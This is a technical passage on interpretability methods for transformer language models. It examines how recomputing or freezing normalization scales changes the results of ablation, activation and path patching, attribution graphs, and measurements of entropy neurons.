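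In models that use LayerNorm, the rescaling does not affect all of a logit difference, because LayerNorm adds its learned bias after the division. Nanda found that in GPT-2 small this bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", on prompts where the total difference between the two names is about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels this effect.

Apart from the bias, the final normalization multiplies every centered logit by the same ratio. A ratio above 1 has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature. With two candidate tokens 2 logits apart, a ratio of 1.05 raises the leader's probability from 88.1% to 89.1%. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a metric based on the correct answer's rank does not change. Rescaling at earlier normalizations can change the order, because it changes what later layers write.

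The direction of the patch also affects the rescaling term, which multiplies the score of the run that receives the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into the run that shows the behavior, from denoising, which puts an activation from the prompt that elicits the behavior into the corrupted run. In the names task, swapping which person acts flips the answer, so the receiving run's score might be +3 under noising and −3 under denoising. In both cases, a scale ratio above 1 pushes the score away from zero and makes the patch look weaker than it is, while a ratio below 1 pulls the score toward zero and makes the patch look stronger.

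Suppose a denoising patch lengthens the final stream enough to give a ratio of 0.9 but carries no information about the names. The logit difference moves from −3 to −2.7. Zhang and Nanda divide the improvement by the full gap between the two runs, which is 6 here, so the patch would appear to restore 5% of the behavior. Nanda points out that, in the extreme case, setting all the logits to zero restores 50%. If the corrupted prompt names three different people instead, its logit difference starts near zero, so rescaling barely changes it.

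### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of ablation on one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, L11H2, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect, the scale ratio exceeded 1 for 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This order makes sense because zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation with a vector that is usually short, and resample ablation with one of ordinary length.

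Zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M reduced the norm of the final residual stream by around 5%. Rushing and Nanda connect this with Heimersheim and Turner's *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), which reports that the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL. If the norm keeps growing, late components have to supply the increase.

Zero ablation can therefore raise the correct token's logit even when the head was supporting that token. If the ablation removes the whole direct effect, the formula gives a rise whenever

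$$1 - \frac{S'}{S} > \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\text{logit}},$$

that is, when removing the head shortens the stream by a larger fraction than the head's share of the logit. In the earlier example the head supplied 0.5 of 15 logits, or 3.3%. If zero ablation shortens the stream by 5%, the logit rises by about 0.26, and an experimenter who looked only at the logit would conclude that the head had been suppressing the right answer. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises on real tokens for a last-layer head with a positive direct effect.

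The gap between ablation methods varies by head. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods did for head L11H3, but all three methods gave similar ratios for another head. The ablation method alone is therefore not enough to predict the rescaling, so the experimenter has to record both scales.

Deleting the stream's largest coordinates is a more drastic form of zero ablation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on two models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. The experiment zeroed four coordinates in the inputs to the ordinary attention layers, once with the RMSNorm denominator recomputed and once with it frozen at its value from just before the deletion. The freeze applied only at the edited site, and later computation ran normally.

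On the SWDE benchmark, the 340-million-parameter model scored 30.5% unedited and 2.3% after the deletion with recomputed normalization. With the denominator frozen it scored 29.7%, so nearly all of the damage on that benchmark came from rescaling. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing lowered the mean score over the benchmarks from 28.9% to 22.3%. Recomputing can thus soften the damage from an ablation or cause most of it. The term "self-repair" describes what rescaling usually does when the deleted head supports the correct answer, but it does not fit every deletion.

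### Backup heads with the scale frozen

In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in the names task. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are ablated. If ablation alone amplifies whatever remains in the stream, normalization might account for part of this increase.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the backups' direct contribution changes when the name movers are ablated. In the intact model, the three name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference directly and the eight backups contributed 0.57. With the name movers ablated, the backups contributed 1.68, and the total logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Each figure uses the final normalization of its own run, so the differences between runs include the effect of the change in scale. But the scale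 ratio would have to be about 3 to explain the backups' whole increase, far more than Rushing and Nanda measured for any single head.

The earlier normalizations could still change how the backups behave. Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking heads by how much the effect on the output grows. Their ranking has an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance would be 0.5.

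They then recorded the mean and the scale (the denominator) of every normalization in the intact model and reused them in all the ablated runs. As a check, they replayed the stored values without ablation, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. The AUC rose to 0.983 when they froze only the scales and to 0.978 when they froze both the scales and the means.

With the scale frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth (0.062 instead of 0.076), so normalization did not create them. The average growth of the other heads fell from roughly zero to −0.030, which means rescaling had been inflating their apparent growth and blurring the contrast with the backups. This is a strong result for one well-studied circuit in a small model, but the ranking has only eight positive cases and the freezing test did not cover the paper's larger models.

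Gong and colleagues also repeated the search with different replacement values, still recomputing normalization. The table shows their results alongside the scale ratios for L11H2.

| Replacement for the head's output | L11H2: tokens with scale ratio above 1 | Finding backups: AUC from ablation in the intact model | Finding backups: AUC from growth after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0.603 | 0.941 |
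| Average output | 98.75% | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Output from another input | 90.66% | 0.691 | 0.961 |

Zero ablation did worst in both searches, which is consistent with the view that it disturbs the scale most. The results support this view only weakly, because the mean did better than resampling and Gong and colleagues did not test whether the scale explains the differences. Still, zero ablation with frozen scales gave a higher AUC (0.983) than any replacement with recomputed scales.

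### Patching the whole residual stream

Patching a head's output replaces only part of the residual stream, and the rescaling term applies to the parts left in place. Experimenters also replace the entire stream at one layer and position, often as a first coarse search. In Nanda's example, sweeping over layers and positions shows that information about which name repeats is at that name's second mention in early layers and moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8.

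Here the argument for freezing mostly disappears. Let $x$ be the stream in the clean run and $y$ the stream from the source run that replaces it, with scales $S_x$ and $S_y$. If the model recomputes, the next layer receives $y/S_y$, exactly the vector it received in the source run. With the clean scale frozen it receives

$$\frac{y}{S_x} = \frac{S_y}{S_x}\cdot\frac{y}{S_y},$$

which points the right way but has the wrong length. Nothing of the old stream remains at that position, so there is nothing for the freeze to protect. Freezing gives the length of the patch an influence that the model itself would have removed.

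When the stream is patched after the last layer, at the position that predicts the next token, the model should produce the source run's logits. It does with recomputed normalization, but with the clean scale every logit (apart from the bias) is multiplied by $S_y/S_x$. If the source stream is 20% longer, the logits are 20% too large and the model looks more confident than it was on either prompt.

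When a patch comes from a similar prompt at the same layer and position, the two streams are often close in length and the error is small. The error grows when the patch moves between layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, a GPT2-XL stream moved ten layers later is about 0.64 times as long as the one it replaces, and dividing by the clean scale leaves the next layer's input too short by the same factor. Patches between layers can still be useful. Rushing and Nanda moved the stream that name movers read into the later backup heads, and the backup heads began to copy names.

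At later positions the ordinary rescaling problem returns, because attention brings the patched content into streams that still hold their original content.

Whole-stream patches also cause errors in attribution patching, a popular shortcut that Nanda introduced. It estimates the effects of many patches at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. In GPT-2 small, it worked well for most head outputs but badly for the whole stream. Nanda had expected near-perfect estimates close to the final layer, where the remaining computation is almost linear, but found that LayerNorm "completely breaks things". The estimates fail because the gradient of a normalization leaves out the part of the change parallel to the stream, which is usually large when the patch replaces the whole stream. Baroni and colleagues give the same explanation.

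Nanda's proposed repair was to treat the scale as a constant when computing the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, analyzed when this helps. Let the clean stream have length 1, and let the patched stream have length $m$ and cosine $c$ with the clean one. At the first normalization, the estimate with a constant scale is off by $|m-1|$. The squared error of the ordinary gradient estimate is larger than the square of that by

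$$(1-mc)(1+mc-2c).$$

When the two streams have equal length, the constant-scale estimate is exact and the ordinary gradient estimate is off by $1-c$. When the patched stream is very close to the clean one, the expression is negative or zero and the ordinary estimate does at least as well. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing helps when the streams have similar norms but point in different directions, and mostly hurts when the patch is small. They analyzed this mathematically and did not test it on models.

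This freeze applies only in the backward pass. The quantity being estimated is still the effect in a run with recomputed normalization, so the freeze doesn't conflict with the argument against freezing normalization in the forward pass.

### The advice to freeze, and the objection to it

Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, where it may behave erratically. They advise staying closer to normal states, either by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing layer normalization during the ablation. They also suggest path patching, the subject of the next section. Heimersheim and Nanda, for a different reason, prefer patching between similar prompts to ablation. A replacement taken from a similar prompt usually resembles the original in length and direction, so the normalization scale barely changes and freezing it makes little difference.

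The objection to freezing is that it measures a computation the model never performs. If the head in the first example stopped contributing and the rest of the model ran normally, the correct logit would fall by 0.21. Freezing gives 0.5 because it divides the ablated residual stream by the scale of the original, longer one. Nanda considers freezing principled if the model does not use normalization to compute anything meaningful and "pretty broken" if it does, and treats whether it does as an open question.

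The objection that freezing normalization is artificial is weaker for ablations, because the recomputed run is artificial too. No input makes a head write the zero vector while everything before it stays the same. Recomputing applies the model's own normalization rule, but to a residual stream the model would not have produced. The objection is stronger for whole-stream patches, where the inserted vector comes from a real run and only freezing creates a mismatch between the stream and its normalization scale.

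Some evidence favors freezing normalization when ranking components. Edin and colleagues scored input tokens with a gradient method that holds the normalization factor constant, then checked the scores by removing tokens from the ordinary model's input. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens damages the prediction more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dropping the freeze lowered comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.59 to 0.37 for Gemma 2 2B. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the method without the freeze matched or beat the full method on this measure for all six datasets. These tests remove many tokens together, so they support freezing as a way to find what matters jointly but provide little evidence about the effect of ablating one head.

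Rushing and Nanda think self-repair often does limited harm to circuit finding. Components vary widely in importance, so a very important head still stands out after losing a third of its measured effect. But if rescaling hides much more of one borderline head's effect than of another's, a fixed threshold can include the less important head in the circuit and exclude the more important one.

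## Path patching with recomputed and with frozen normalization

Ablating an attention head changes the norm of the residual stream for every later component, including those that don't use the head's output. Path patching limits the change to one sender and one receiver, so the other components keep their clean inputs and normalization scales. But the receiver still has to normalize its patched input, using either a recomputed scale or the frozen clean one.

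### The original algorithm

Wang and colleagues start from two inputs, one sender and one or more receivers. The original input is a sentence from the names task, and the new input is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The sender is an attention head. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream just before the last normalization. The algorithm takes four runs:

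1. Run the model on the new input and record its activations.
2. Run the model on the original input and record its activations.
3. Run the original input again. Hold every attention head's output at its recorded value, except the sender's, and give the sender its output from the new input. Let the MLPs and the normalizations recompute, and save the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run the original input once more, overwrite only the receivers with the saved values, and let everything else run as usual.

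The change in logit difference from the clean run to the last run measures how much the path matters. Wang and colleagues average this change over more than 200 pairs of inputs.

The original path patching method recomputes normalization. Wang and colleagues note at the third step that "MLPs and layer norm are recomputed". They use the word "freeze" for the outputs of attention heads. Holding those outputs fixed blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through another head, but leaves routes through MLPs open.

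The normalization scales change in two runs. In the run with the other heads held fixed, the sender's new output changes the scale before each later MLP at that token position and before the receiver. In the final run, the sender writes its original output again, so the scales change only after the receiver, whose output is now different.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last normalization remains. Its scale is also recomputed, so the measured direct effect includes the rescaling term.

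With this receiver, Wang and colleagues found that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) sharply lowers the logit difference, which is how they identified the name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raises it. To see what the heads write, they also took the dot product of each head's output with a name's unembedding vector, without applying the final normalization. They acknowledge that these products have the wrong scale but report that more complicated corrections gave similar correlations.

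### A query with its own scale

In an ordinary run, the heads in a GPT-2 layer compute their queries, keys and values from the same normalized copy of the residual stream at each position, so they share a normalization scale there. Path patching replaces that shared copy with separate copies for different heads or inputs.

Wang and colleagues traced the name movers back through their queries at the last token. They did not patch the values because these seemed only to copy names, or the keys because a name early in the sentence probably carries little information about the task. Their experiment creates a combination of scales that no ordinary run produces. The name mover's query comes from a stream with a new scale, while its keys and values, even at the last token, and the inputs of every other head in the layer keep their clean normalization.

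The new scale can change where the head attends because, apart from bias terms, it multiplies every attention score by the same factor. Suppose a name mover gives two tokens scores of 4 and 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 88% and 12%. If the patch makes the stream 10% longer without changing anything the query matrix responds to, the scores fall to 3.64 and 1.82 and the weights become 86% and 14%. If the scale is frozen, the weights don't change.

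Scale alone does not explain the main finding, though. Wang and colleagues found four heads that lowered the logit difference when patched into the name movers' queries. They called them S-inhibition heads, because these heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Replacing the heads' outputs with ones that carried the opposite signals about the names moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers copied the wrong name. Multiplying a query by a positive number can flatten or sharpen attention, but (bias aside) it cannot reverse the order of the scores.

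### One copy of the computation for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two layers and skip connections, $G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$, where $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$. The input reaches the output along four paths, so they rewrite the network as a function of four separate inputs:

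$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

The expansion, called Treeify, gives each later part its own copy of the computation it depends on, so the experimenter can change one path's input without changing the others. When all four slots have the same input, the expanded network is equivalent to the original.

Wang and colleagues patch the path they care about and look for a change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead patch every path that should be unimportant under a hypothesis, and they count a small change in the output as evidence for the hypothesis.

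This scheme treats the layer norm before an attention head as part of the head. Each copy of a head therefore normalizes its own input, which may mix terms computed from the reference input $x_r$ and the counterfactual input $x_c$. If only the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ is unimportant, $f_1$ normalizes $f_0(x_c) + x_r$, while the terms that go straight to the output are still $f_0(x_r) + x_r$.

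One of their motivating cases is that $f_1$ might not use $f_0$'s output because $f_1$ is an attention layer that reads from a different subspace. Separate subspaces are not enough if $f_1$ includes a normalization, because $f_0$'s output can still change the length that $f_1$ divides by. Let $x_r = (3,0)$, let $f_0$ write $(0,4)$ on the reference input and $(0,1)$ on the counterfactual, and let $f_1$ respond only to the first coordinate. After normalization, that coordinate is $3/5 = 0.6$ in the clean run and $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ in the patched one, so the path would count as important in the test. If $f_0$ had written $(0,-4)$ on the counterfactual, the length would have been the same and the test would have shown no effect.

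Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all the unimportant paths, partly to keep redundant components consistent with each other. If three layers compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs, using a different counterfactual for each would produce an average that no single input gives. The same argument applies to the length of the stream. Contributions that normally point the same way add up to a long vector, but contributions from unrelated inputs would partly cancel, which would shorten the stream and raise the scale ratio.

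They tested the method on the induction heads of a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on web text. These heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Nathan" has appeared once, they make "athan" likely after a second "N". The textbook account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss, and adding further paths raised that to 73.5%. The remainder includes the effect of the paths still missing and any effect the mixed inputs had on the normalization scales.

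### Edge patching

Edge patching tests a single connection between two components. In a pre-norm model, the input to a receiver $v$, before normalization, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. If the experimenter changes only what the sender $u$ contributes to that sum, the new input is

$$x_v' = x_v + (u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Constructing the patched input $x_v'$ for a given edge this way is exact and doesn't require running the layers in between. The method is fast because it needs only two sets of recorded outputs, one for each input. The receiver then normalizes $x_v'$, dividing by the scale of the changed vector.

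An edge in this sense consists only of the skip connection. A route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver is two edges in sequence, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as part of the direct path. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same pair of heads, even when both recompute the normalization scale.

The equation holds only when the normalization is inside the receiver, so it fails in a post-norm model. In Gemma 2 the sum is still exact, but the heads in a layer share an output divisor. An experimenter patching a single head must decide whether swapping its output also changes the divisor applied to the other heads.

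Edge patching also increases the number of scales. An attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads with three inputs each, so patching every input separately can give one stream position 36 different scales, where the ordinary model has one.

### Dividing every contribution by the clean scale

Under the frozen convention the receiver divides by the scale from the clean run, whatever the experimenter changes upstream. Let $w$ be the direction a receiver responds to. Leaving centering aside, its input splits into one term per sender:

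$$\frac{w\cdot x_v}{S} = \sum_u \frac{w\cdot u}{S}.$$

When any set of senders changes, the total changes by the sum of the changes in their terms. A single clean run gives $S$ and every output $u$, so the experimenter can score all the edges into a receiver without running the model again.

The stream $x = (3,4)$ shows how the conventions differ. The scale is again the vector's length, and the receiver responds to the second coordinate. Sender $a$ wrote $(0,1)$, sender $b$ wrote $(1,0)$, and the experimenter removes one or both contributions.

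| Removed | Stream | Recomputed scale | Change | Frozen scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 0.800 | | 0.8 | |
| $a$ | (3, 3) | 0.707 | −0.093 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| $b$ | (2, 4) | 0.894 | +0.094 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 0.832 | +0.032 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With a recomputed scale, $b$ has as large an effect as $a$, although it wrote nothing that the receiver responds to. The effects also don't add, since the separate effects sum to almost zero but removing both senders raises the receiver's input by 0.032. The measured importance of $a$ depends on the order of removal, because removing $a$ lowers the input by 0.093 while $b$ is present and by 0.062 after $b$ is removed. With the frozen scale, $b$ has no effect and $a$ always accounts for 0.2.

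These interactions can build up when an experimenter prunes a circuit one edge at a time. For example, a stream made of 100 perpendicular writes of length 1 has a total length of 10, so a receiver that responds to only one of them has a clean input of 0.1 after normalization. Removing any one of the other writes raises this input by about 0.5%, so a threshold of 1% would discard all 99. Removing all 99 together raises the input tenfold, to 1.0. With frozen normalization, it stays at 0.1 throughout.

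Few experimenters would zero out that much. Both path patching methods above substitute outputs from another input, so the residual stream does not collapse this way. The problem is more serious for tests that delete everything outside a proposed circuit.

Some effects remain non-additive when the scale is frozen. If the keys are fixed, contributions to a query add up in the attention scores, but the softmax that follows is nonlinear, and so are the MLPs that path patching recomputes. Heads can also respond to one another's output. A study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, described in the next part, found that ablating its indirect paths raised the loss about twice as much when head 11.10 could react as when 11.10's input from 10.7 stayed intact. Both heads suppress words that the model is about to repeat, and 11.10 suppresses them more when it no longer receives 10.7's output. Freezing the normalization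 would not remove that interaction.

### Papers that freeze the scale

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 and investigated why certain heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. They altered the outputs of the name movers and of 10.7, then edited the resulting changes into the queries of later heads. One version kept only the part of each change along the correct name's unembedding vector, and the other removed that part. When making these edits, they "froze the Layer Norm scaling factor" at its value from the original run.

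Freezing the scale suits this question because projecting a vector onto one direction, or deleting that direction, changes its length, and a recomputed scale would then have altered the rest of the query. Deleting the name direction made little difference to what most of the backup heads contributed, so McDougall and colleagues concluded that something perpendicular to that direction must control them.

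Elsewhere in the paper, they studied which tokens the head attends to by working from the weights and scaling every input to length $\sqrt{n}$, the length normalization would have given it. They ran everything in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, with settings that rewrite the weights so that layer normalization only divides by the scale. Since layer normalization then subtracts no mean, freezing the scale is the same as freezing both the scale and the mean.

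*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It splits each feature's activation into contributions from the attention heads and then, with the attention patterns frozen, from the source tokens. A recursive version of the method traces a feature further back through the model. Beyond the value vectors, this tracing passes through a normalization, so the contributions add up only if the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues list the paper, along with *Copy Suppression*, among the works that approximate LayerNorm as linear.

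*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also requires frozen normalization. It inserts trained modules into GPT-2 small to make the graph "strictly linear" through the MLPs and the part of attention that moves content. GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm throughout, so the graph can be linear only if the LayerNorm divisors are fixed.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building attribution graphs. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can write to all later ones. It freezes "attention patterns and normalization denominators" at their values on the prompt being studied and adds back the transcoder's errors as constants. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly on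 that prompt. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' own activation functions, so the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

With frozen denominators, early writes are still diluted as the residual stream grows, because a feature's contribution to layer 12 is divided by the clean scale at layer 12. If the model uses that information in late layers, it therefore has to keep amplifying it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but can hide a chain that the model uses.

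*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model that removes noise in four steps. LayerNorm "recomputes its mean" but keeps its denominator fixed, so only the scale is frozen. Before pruning, the contributions for a given prompt, denoising step and target feature add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant. A single backward pass computes all the edges into that feature.

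### Testing frozen attributions on the original model

Baroni and colleagues compared the two conventions on the simplest path, from a head straight to the logits. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, let the last LayerNorm recompute, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They then calculated the same head's contribution using the clean scale. Over 1,000 sequences in GPT-2 small, the average gap was 49.07% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. The gap was zero in their version of the model without LayerNorm, where the two calculations are algebraically equivalent.

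The test probably overstates the gap for a typical patching experiment, because it tracks the full logit of one token and deletes each head's output instead of replacing it. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate patching, had about as much error in the model without LayerNorm, so other nonlinearities must cause much of that error.

Attribution graphs pass through many frozen normalizations, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. They point out that the direct edges in a graph are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when the attention patterns stay fixed, because the test only measures the linear effect that the graph already calculated. The informative test is whether a change to feature A reaches feature C through feature B.

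On 20 prompts in an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs rank connections sensibly. It provides little evidence about the frozen scales in particular, because a rank correlation does not measure the sizes of the effects, and they also ignored the signs.

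A stricter test applies the same perturbation to the frozen and original models and compares the whole change in the residual stream. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, the lowest possible error at a cosine similarity of 0.8 is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even with the best choice of length. Most of the error would then come from the direction of the frozen model's change, and little from its length.

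After several layers the sizes diverged badly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the missing denominators are the reason. This is plausible because the original model divides by a larger number when a perturbation lengthens the stream, and the frozen model does not. But the freeze cannot be the whole explanation, because the error in size was worse for larger feature dictionaries and the denominators are frozen in all of them. The original model's attention patterns were also frozen, so the comparison leaves out any error from shifts in attention.

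Individual mechanisms held up better when tested. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing the last digit but keeping the rough size. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91. They often had to set features to large negative multiples of their original values before the output changed, and a frozen graph does not predict how such a large change affects the normalization scales.

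Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs on complete images. They multiplied a feature's activation by a factor, used the transcoder to compute the MLP that hosts it, and let the rest of the model run normally, with its normalizations recomputed. The edges from text to image were strongest at the start of generation and weakened later. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

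They also tried to correct the model's habit of coloring certain objects red whatever the prompt asked for. Every method changed four features, including the same target feature, and the methods differed only in how they chose the other three. On 240 images per method, one annotator, who did not know which method had produced an image, recorded these outcomes:

| Choice of features | Requested color | Object destroyed |
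|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Target feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Target and three that often fire with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Target and three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The 5.4-point difference in color between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's advantage is that interventions chosen with it spoiled fewer objects. The experiment compares ways of choosing features, so it supports using the graph to choose which features to change. It does not test the sizes of the frozen contributions, because each intervention multiplied activations by −80, far too large a change for the clean scale to remain a good approximation.

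## What each choice measures when the scale itself carries an effect

Freezing the scale leaves out any effect a component has through changing the length of the residual stream. For most components, this hardly affects the model's predictions. But the last layer of many language models contains a few neurons that work mainly by lengthening the stream, and a frozen scale hides most of their effect.

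### The scale as a mediator

A component's output affects a later layer's input by two routes. It is part of the vector being normalized (the numerator), and it helps determine the scale that the vector is divided by (the denominator). In a causal graph, the component therefore has one arrow to the layer's input and another to the scale, which has its own arrow to the layer's input.

Statisticians study graphs of this shape with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the rest. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of quitting smoking, which may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. To isolate the rest of the benefit, Robins and Greenland compared continuing to smoke with quitting while somehow keeping blood pressure at the level it would have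 had under smoking.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators of the effect that changing the prompt has on the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise describe patching as measuring the indirect effect through the patched component. For normalization, the treatment is instead the change to the component, and the mediator is the scale.

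Let $Y(v, s)$ be the output when the vector $v$ enters the normalization and the divisor is $s$. As before, $x$ and $S$ come from the clean run, and $x+d$ and $S'$ come from the intervened run.

| Quantity | Change in output | Name in mediation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed effect | $Y(x+d, S') - Y(x, S)$ | Total effect |
| Numerator effect (frozen scale) | $Y(x+d, S) - Y(x, S)$ | Natural, or pure, direct effect |
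| Scale effect | $Y(x, S') - Y(x, S)$ | Natural, or pure, indirect effect |

To get the scale effect, the experimenter divides the clean vector by the scale from the intervened run, which changes the vector's size but not its content.

### Why the two parts need not sum to the whole

The recomputed effect equals the sum of the other two plus an interaction:

$$Y(x+d,S') - Y(x+d,S) - Y(x,S') + Y(x,S).$$

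If the output is a linear function of the normalized vector, as a logit is at the final normalization, the interaction simplifies to $(S/S'-1)$ times the numerator effect. In the earlier example, the stream went from $(3,4)$ to $(3,3)$. For a component that responds to the second coordinate, the numerator effect is −0.2 and the scale effect is +0.143. They sum to −0.057, but the recomputed effect is −0.093. The remaining −0.036 is the interaction, which arises because the rescaling amplifies a coordinate of 3 instead of 4.

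Judea Pearl shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change restores the removed vector while keeping the intervened run's scale, which raises the second coordinate from 0.707 to 0.943, a gain of 0.236. Subtracting that gain from the indirect effect of 0.143 again gives a total effect of −0.093. In a linear system, removing the vector and restoring it would have equal and opposite effects, so the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total. With normalization, the same vector has a larger effect when the divisor is smaller.

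Splitting the effect into exactly two parts requires assigning the interaction to one of them. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) distinguishes "pure" effects, which exclude the interaction, from "total" effects, which include it. Subtracting the frozen result from the recomputed one assigns the interaction to the scale, and self-repair in a last-layer head is such a difference. In the earlier example with a 15-logit token, self-repair was 0.29, while the scale effect alone was 0.30.

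Many normalization scales come after a component in an early layer. An experimenter who freezes only the final one counts the effects of the earlier ones as numerator effects. The 30% self-repair figure has the same limitation. Last-layer neurons don't have this problem, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them.

### Neurons that work through the denominator

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 have very long output vectors that barely affect any logit. Training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, should have shrunk these vectors unless they were useful. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because raising their activation has an unusually large effect on the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how evenly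 a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons regulate a model's confidence. It decomposes the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response drops almost to zero around the 755th, so the last dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. Their output makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

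Suppose the rest of the final stream has length 30 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 20 that the unembedding ignores, so the full stream has length 36.1. If the two leading tokens are 2.5 logits apart, the leader gets 92.4% of their combined probability. Removing the neuron's vector shortens the stream to 30. With the scale recomputed, the gap widens to 3.0 logits and the leader gets 95.3%. With the scale frozen, the gap stays at 2.5 logits and the neuron appears to do nothing.

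Stolfo and colleagues measured both quantities in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. They set one neuron's activation to its average and recorded the absolute change in the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives the actual next token. They did this once with the final scale recomputed and once with it frozen at its clean value. The freeze covered only the scale, since LayerNorm still subtracted the new mean.

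For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, the frozen and recomputed effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the frozen effect was substantially smaller than the recomputed one, and for some neurons it was only a small fraction of the recomputed effect. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the ignored directions also depended most on the scale.

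Stolfo and colleagues express that dependence as one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the recomputed effect. For entropy neurons it was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The samples for the larger models were small, with 7,680 tokens each for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. The measure can also be negative, so it isn't a true share. This happens when the two routes push in opposite directions and the frozen effect exceeds the recomputed one. In the $(3,4)$ example it would be about −1.15. Stolfo and colleagues preferred this measure to the indirect effect because they were looking for neurons with little direct effect, and a large indirect effect would also flag neurons that strongly boost one particular token.

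They suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, explains some of the variation between models. Two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, and the one trained with it had an unembedding with a more pronounced set of ignored directions.

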